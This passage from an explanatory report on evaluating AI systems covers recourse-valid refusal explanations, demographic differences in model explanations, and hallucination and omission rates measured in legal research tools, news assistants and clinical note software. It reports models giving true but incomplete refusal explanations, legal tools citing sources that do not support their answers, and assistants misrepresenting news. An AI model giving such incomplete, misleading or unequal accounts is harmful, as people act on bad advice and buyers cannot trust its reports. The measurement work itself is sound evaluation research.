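*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied refusals like the bank's. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the US has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A Gemma model explained only that the assets were too high. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that brought its assets under the limit would be refused again because it owned a home.

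Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. When several independent reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation must mention at least one fact from every reason. A single fact is enough if all the reasons share it. The bank's explanation about debts is not recourse-valid because it covers only one of the two reasons for refusal.

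The study used seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. Because a program can apply these rules exactly, no person or model has to judge whether a change would work. Twenty models explained refusals, most of which had several reasons:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations when several reasons apply |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
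| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |

The frontier models averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

Checking whether an explanation is true doesn't reveal this kind of failure. Three model judges rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings hardly distinguished valid explanations from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but another judge scored only 0.67.

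Recourse validity is still a generous standard, because it requires only that some change to the mentioned facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests it. Arunkumar V also had 13 models write explanations to the person concerned, then made exactly the changes the models advised. Depending on the model, 37% to 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked as written in only 8% to 56%. The 8% to 56% range is less certain because a language model extracted the advice from each explanation and nobody checked that step by hand.

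In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts that the applicant can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, so no advice could help. The right explanation would make this clear, but the study didn't measure whether models do this. The percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, and the models' results come from a sample that Arunkumar V drew to include many refusals with several reasons. Neither measures how often real applicants face such refusals or get bad advice.

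### Explanations for different groups

A system can make the same decision about two people and explain it better to one of them. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain decisions in 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, so only the explanation could vary.

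The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average. All eight measures, which also covered tone, hedging and reading level, showed statistically significant differences. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test measured only the size of each difference, not its direction. Changing a name will usually alter a text at least slightly, so the typical difference will be above zero even if each group gets the longer explanation half of the time. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much variation is normal. Veldanda also reports the direction of the differences, and these results suggest that different groups do worse on different measures.

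One rough proxy for faithfulness is how much a model's explanation of a decision differs from its explanation of the opposite decision about the same person. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 78% to 95% but had no significant effect on style. Veldanda calls the measure a heuristic and points out that equally vague explanations for everyone would also produce a small gap.

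An employer or bank would learn more from comparing how often the advice works for each group. A difference of 30 words may not matter to an applicant, but it does matter if the advice works for 90% of one group and 70% of another.

### Which tests could go into a contract

Usefulness has the best metric, at least for decisions that follow written rules. The tester can make the advised changes, rerun the rules and see whether the decision changes. The bank's requirement might read: "For at least 95% of refusals, making the changes that the explanation advises, and no others, shall reverse the decision. If no change within the applicant's power can reverse it, the explanation shall state this." By the same arithmetic as for hallucinations, 59 randomly chosen refusals without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the requirement is met. If a language model makes the decision instead,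 the tester can rerun it on the changed application, but should do so several times because its decisions may vary.

Counterfactual simulatability is a good enough test of faithfulness to compare suppliers on yes-or-no decisions about structured records, such as loan or job applications. The buyer should require that the system's explanations help predict its decisions better than another model's explanations do, not just better than no explanation, and should cap the share that mislead every predictor. A good average doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues also consider free-text answers an open problem. A hint test can still check for one specific influence. For example, a bank could add a branch manager's opinion to some applications and require the explanation to acknowledge it whenever it changes the decision. The contract would have to specify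 which text counts as the explanation and whether merely mentioning the opinion is enough.

Ratings are an easy way to measure how convincing people find an explanation, but a supplier can raise them without making the explanations any truer. To test whether people understand the explanations, a buyer should give the intended readers a task. For the handbook assistant, the tester could show employees a mix of right and wrong answers, each with the passage the assistant cites, and record how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they reject. The buyer can repeat the test without the passages to find out whether they help.

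## Rates measured in deployed products

A product usually adds a search engine and hidden instructions to the language model, and the supplier may replace the model without notice. Some researchers have therefore tested finished products or used questions from real users. Their results are closer to what a buyer will experience than benchmark scores are, but they still depend on who chose the questions and who graded the answers.

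### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have made unusually strong promises about hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. Like the handbook assistant, both companies' tools retrieve documents for a language model to answer from.

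Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools. They publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The set has 80 general legal questions, 70 about law that varies between courts or has changed, 22 with a false premise and 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand. A separate grader, who saw only the written instructions, agreed with the original verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77).

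An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support it, and ungrounded if it cites nothing for its main claims. For example, in 2024 the US Constitution protected same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues count incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. Their standard is stricter than ordinary groundedness because a tool that accurately summarises an overruled case still fails, just as the handbook assistant would if it repeated the outdated 20 days of leave.

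| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | about 45% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool. With 202 questions, Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% is uncertain by about five percentage points, and Westlaw's rate of 33% by about six. Westlaw's longer answers explain some of the gap. If its tool made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its hallucination rate would be about 26%.

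LexisNexis could reply that these results don't contradict its promise if "hallucination-free" means only that the cited document exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case by a different judge. That citation is hallucination-free by this definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would then be perfect. LexisNexis later explained that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. Such a promise is of little use to a lawyer who wants to know whether a case supports an argument.

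*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes an even more demanding definition. A cited source would have to support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings, and evaluators would also consider relevant authority that the answer left out.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guides and articles. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes a critic who told the researchers to use the actual legal research tool. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* says the company designed the product to decline questions its guides don't cover. This explains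 well why 62% of the answers were incomplete, but it is a weaker defence of the hallucinations, since the tool could have declined those questions too.

Thomson Reuters then granted access to its main tool, though the two sides disagree about whether this happened just before or just after publication. The researchers ran the same questions on it, and the result was worse for the company, as LawNext reported in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Meanwhile, its rival LexisNexis had used the first version of the study in advertising. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis claimed more than three times the accuracy rate of the Thomson Reuters product, but the comparison was with the tool that wasn't meant for the job.

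In a second reply, Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which used hundreds of real customers' questions. Two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suspected that the study had included types of question its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are hard and that their rates aren't estimates of how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use.

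The 42% and 90% figures could both be right, because they come from different questions and possibly different definitions of accuracy. The company's reply includes neither its questions nor its grading rules. The hard questions were still a fair test of the advertising, since a single hallucination disproves a claim that there are none, but the results don't show what hallucination rate a law firm should expect. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten would be inaccurate, which is five times the handbook contract's limit.

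These rates are also far above the roughly 1% that the best models reached on Vectara's old set of news articles. Vectara's test gives the model the right text, whereas a legal tool has to find it. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For Westlaw's tool, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Several of its answers reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

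### Later tests of legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 research questions, one of which it discarded because of an error. Law firms supplied reference answers for most of the questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citation quality.

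Neither Westlaw's tool nor Lexis+ AI appears in these results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will be better than the market's overall. The scoring also gave partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean 20% of answers contained a hallucination.

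Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the two market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, on their tools for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people claim benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis' 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the existing provisions, but half of the provisions it reported were wrong. LexisNexis' tool was more often right when it reported a provision, but it missed 71% of the existing ones.

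Afane and colleagues' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. They then checked its apparent errors and found that many came from gaps in the reference answers, which government lawyers had compiled over six months. Correcting these gaps raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so only the 83% is comparable with those tools' scores. Some of the 596 provisions that Westlaw's tool supposedly invented may be real. The researchers also had to shorten the background to each question to fit that tool's 300-character limit.

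*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation measures a different task. News reports of errors can't replace these evaluations. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026, and Afane and colleagues count more than 400 court cases with fabricated citations or statutes. These cases show that errors still reach the courts, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI.

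### News assistants

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other media organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source doesn't have).

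The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. This isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes sourcing problems, which were the most common at 31% and include true answers that cite no source. Significant accuracy problems, the closest match to factuality, affected 20%.

The 45% is also an average across four assistants with very different rates. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the average would be 34%. The study weighted the assistants equally, so the rate people actually encounter depends on which assistants they use.

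Some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question produced about 90 answers, so with a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same question, 2,709 answers provide about as much information as 500 independent ones.

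Two features of the study may have affected the sourcing results in particular. The prompts included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would add. The judges worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were citing, so they knew the material well but had an interest in how AI companies treat it.

The results are consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's first place on Google DeepMind's FACTS suite later that year. Gemini 3 Pro was a newer model, and a closed-book factuality test wouldn't penalise a correct answer with a broken link.

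In the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The 37% figure is uncertain by about nine points because a single broadcaster had at most 120 answers to the shared questions. The EBU announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025).

### Clinical notes and what they leave out

Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of error in these notes. A hallucination is a sentence in the note that the transcript doesn't support. An omission is a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that is missing from the note. Either error is "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

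The study covered 450 notes, generated from 25 transcripts using 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

A hallucination rate doesn't measure omissions. A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentences, and a blank note would score zero. In this study there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that set a limit only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors. Limits on hallucinations and omissions also need different denominators. The share of relevant sentences omitted must be higher than 3.45%, because the transcript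 sentences used to calculate that figure include greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

With a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences, the software would meet a 2% limit set per sentence but would probably fail the same limit set per note. The average note has 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in the unit counted, such as sentences or notes, could alone produce much of that range.

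The 1.47% is an average over all 18 set-ups, including failed ones, not the rate of any one product. One set-up produced 9 hallucinations and 138 omissions in its 25 notes. Another, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 54 hallucinations and 235 omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain an average of at least one error and four omissions. The software looks competitive by comparison, but the human figures come from a different study with its own definition of an error.

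The test also used transcripts of mock consultations, from the public PriMock collection, rather than recordings from live clinics. Real consultations may have more background noise, interruptions and unusual cases. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* lists all seven authors as affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company, and describes the work as part of developing their own note-writing system. A hospital should repeat the test on its own consultations before relying on the figures.

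### Real conversations with different names

A developer can sample its own traffic, which outsiders can't do. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used about 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT to test whether the chatbot treats users differently because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

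The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, took the first message of each conversation and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which reply was for the woman and which was for the man. When they had included that information, it had labeled almost any difference harmful.

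Because replies vary by chance, the metric subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a model asked for project ideas suggests either engineering or education. If it suggests each half the time to both men and women, a random pair of replies, one to a man and one to a woman, has a 25% chance of matching the stereotype (engineering for the man, education for the woman) and a 25% chance of reversing it, so the net rate is zero. If it suggests engineering to 60% of men and 40% of women, the chances are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

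On random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models, and the quality of the replies did not differ significantly between groups. These rates are low partly because many prompts leave little room for a stereotype. For example, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to "What is 44:4" whether the user was named Melissa or Anthony. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, so a company that sells a story-writing tool should look at the rate for stories.

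The results for race are less certain because the judge agreed less with human raters. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. To protect users' privacy, the human raters saw only replies to prompts from public datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable on the private conversations used for the headline figure.

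Outsiders can't check that figure because the prompts are private, but they can repeat the method on public conversations, since the paper explains how to give the models a user's name. Swapping names doesn't test whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect or ask about different subjects. The study concerns fairness to the person using the chatbot, so it doesn't conflict with the gaps of up to 12 percentage points that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring, where the model judges somebody else.

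### Whether users notice errors

Users' opinions are much easier to collect than expert grades. The System Hallucination Scale, the questionnaire by Müller and colleagues, takes about four minutes. It covers five topics, each with one positive and one negative statement that users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Each topic's score is the positive statement's rating minus the negative statement's rating, divided by four. If a user rates "The response was factually reliable" 1 and "The LLM frequently generated false or fabricated information" −2, the accuracy score is 0.75.

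In the trial, participants each tried two of five free chatbots. They asked at least three questions on subjects they knew and three trick questions, such as one about the career of an invented chemist. Users agreed in 44% of the ratings that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, and in 23% that it had produced false information frequently. Because the trial encouraged people to provoke errors, neither figure describes ordinary use.

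Müller and colleagues propose testing whether these scores track real errors by having experts check at least 200 rated conversations. They expect a correlation of at least 0.4 between the scores and factual accuracy, and say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.2. It will probably be weak, because people can't report errors they don't notice. In BBC research cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Thomson Reuters described its customers as extremely positive even when they found inaccuracies. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of a low hallucination rate, although complaints can show testers where to look for errors.

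### When the product or its users change

A random sample of logged answers, graded by competent people, is the best evidence of how often the handbook assistant hallucinates in its current use, but it can't show what will happen after an update. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study, and LexisNexis released a second generation of the tool soon after testing ended. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, one change to the process increased the number of hallucinations sixfold.

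Users may start asking different questions even if the product stays the same. Employees who find that the assistant handles simple questions about leave well may start asking it about dismissal or parental rights. The measured rate could then rise even though the assistant answers each type of question as well as before. Magesh and colleagues make a similar point that lawyers' use of a tool depends partly on how reliable they think it is.

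The buyer can separate the two effects by replaying old questions, much as OpenAI did with names. If the old and new versions answer the same logged questions, a difference can't come from a change in what employees ask. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with separate samples takes about 2,300 answers per version, but about 790 shared questions could be enough in the best case, where the update spoils 1% of the answers and repairs none. More shared questions are needed if answers also vary by chance between runs.

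Replaying old questions works only if the supplier announces updates and keeps the old version available for a while, so the contract should require both. The buyer also needs to sample new questions regularly, because the old ones don't cover subjects that employees have only recently started asking about.
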